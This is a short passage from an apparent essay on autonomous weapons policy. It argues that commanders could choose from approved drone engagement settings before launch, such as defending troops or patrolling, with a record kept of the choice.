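This would answer the objection from missile defence, and most of the objection from attacks on radars and other military equipment with nobody near it. It would not help the platoon, because the truck speeding towards the soldiers and the truck on the farm road belong to the same category. The commander may know that waiting is more dangerous in the first case, but the drone usually lacks that information. An army could let the commander choose from a few approved settings before launch, such as one for defending troops under attack and one for patrols. On the farm road he would have to use the patrol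 setting, and if he chose the other, the record would show that he had claimed an attack was under way.
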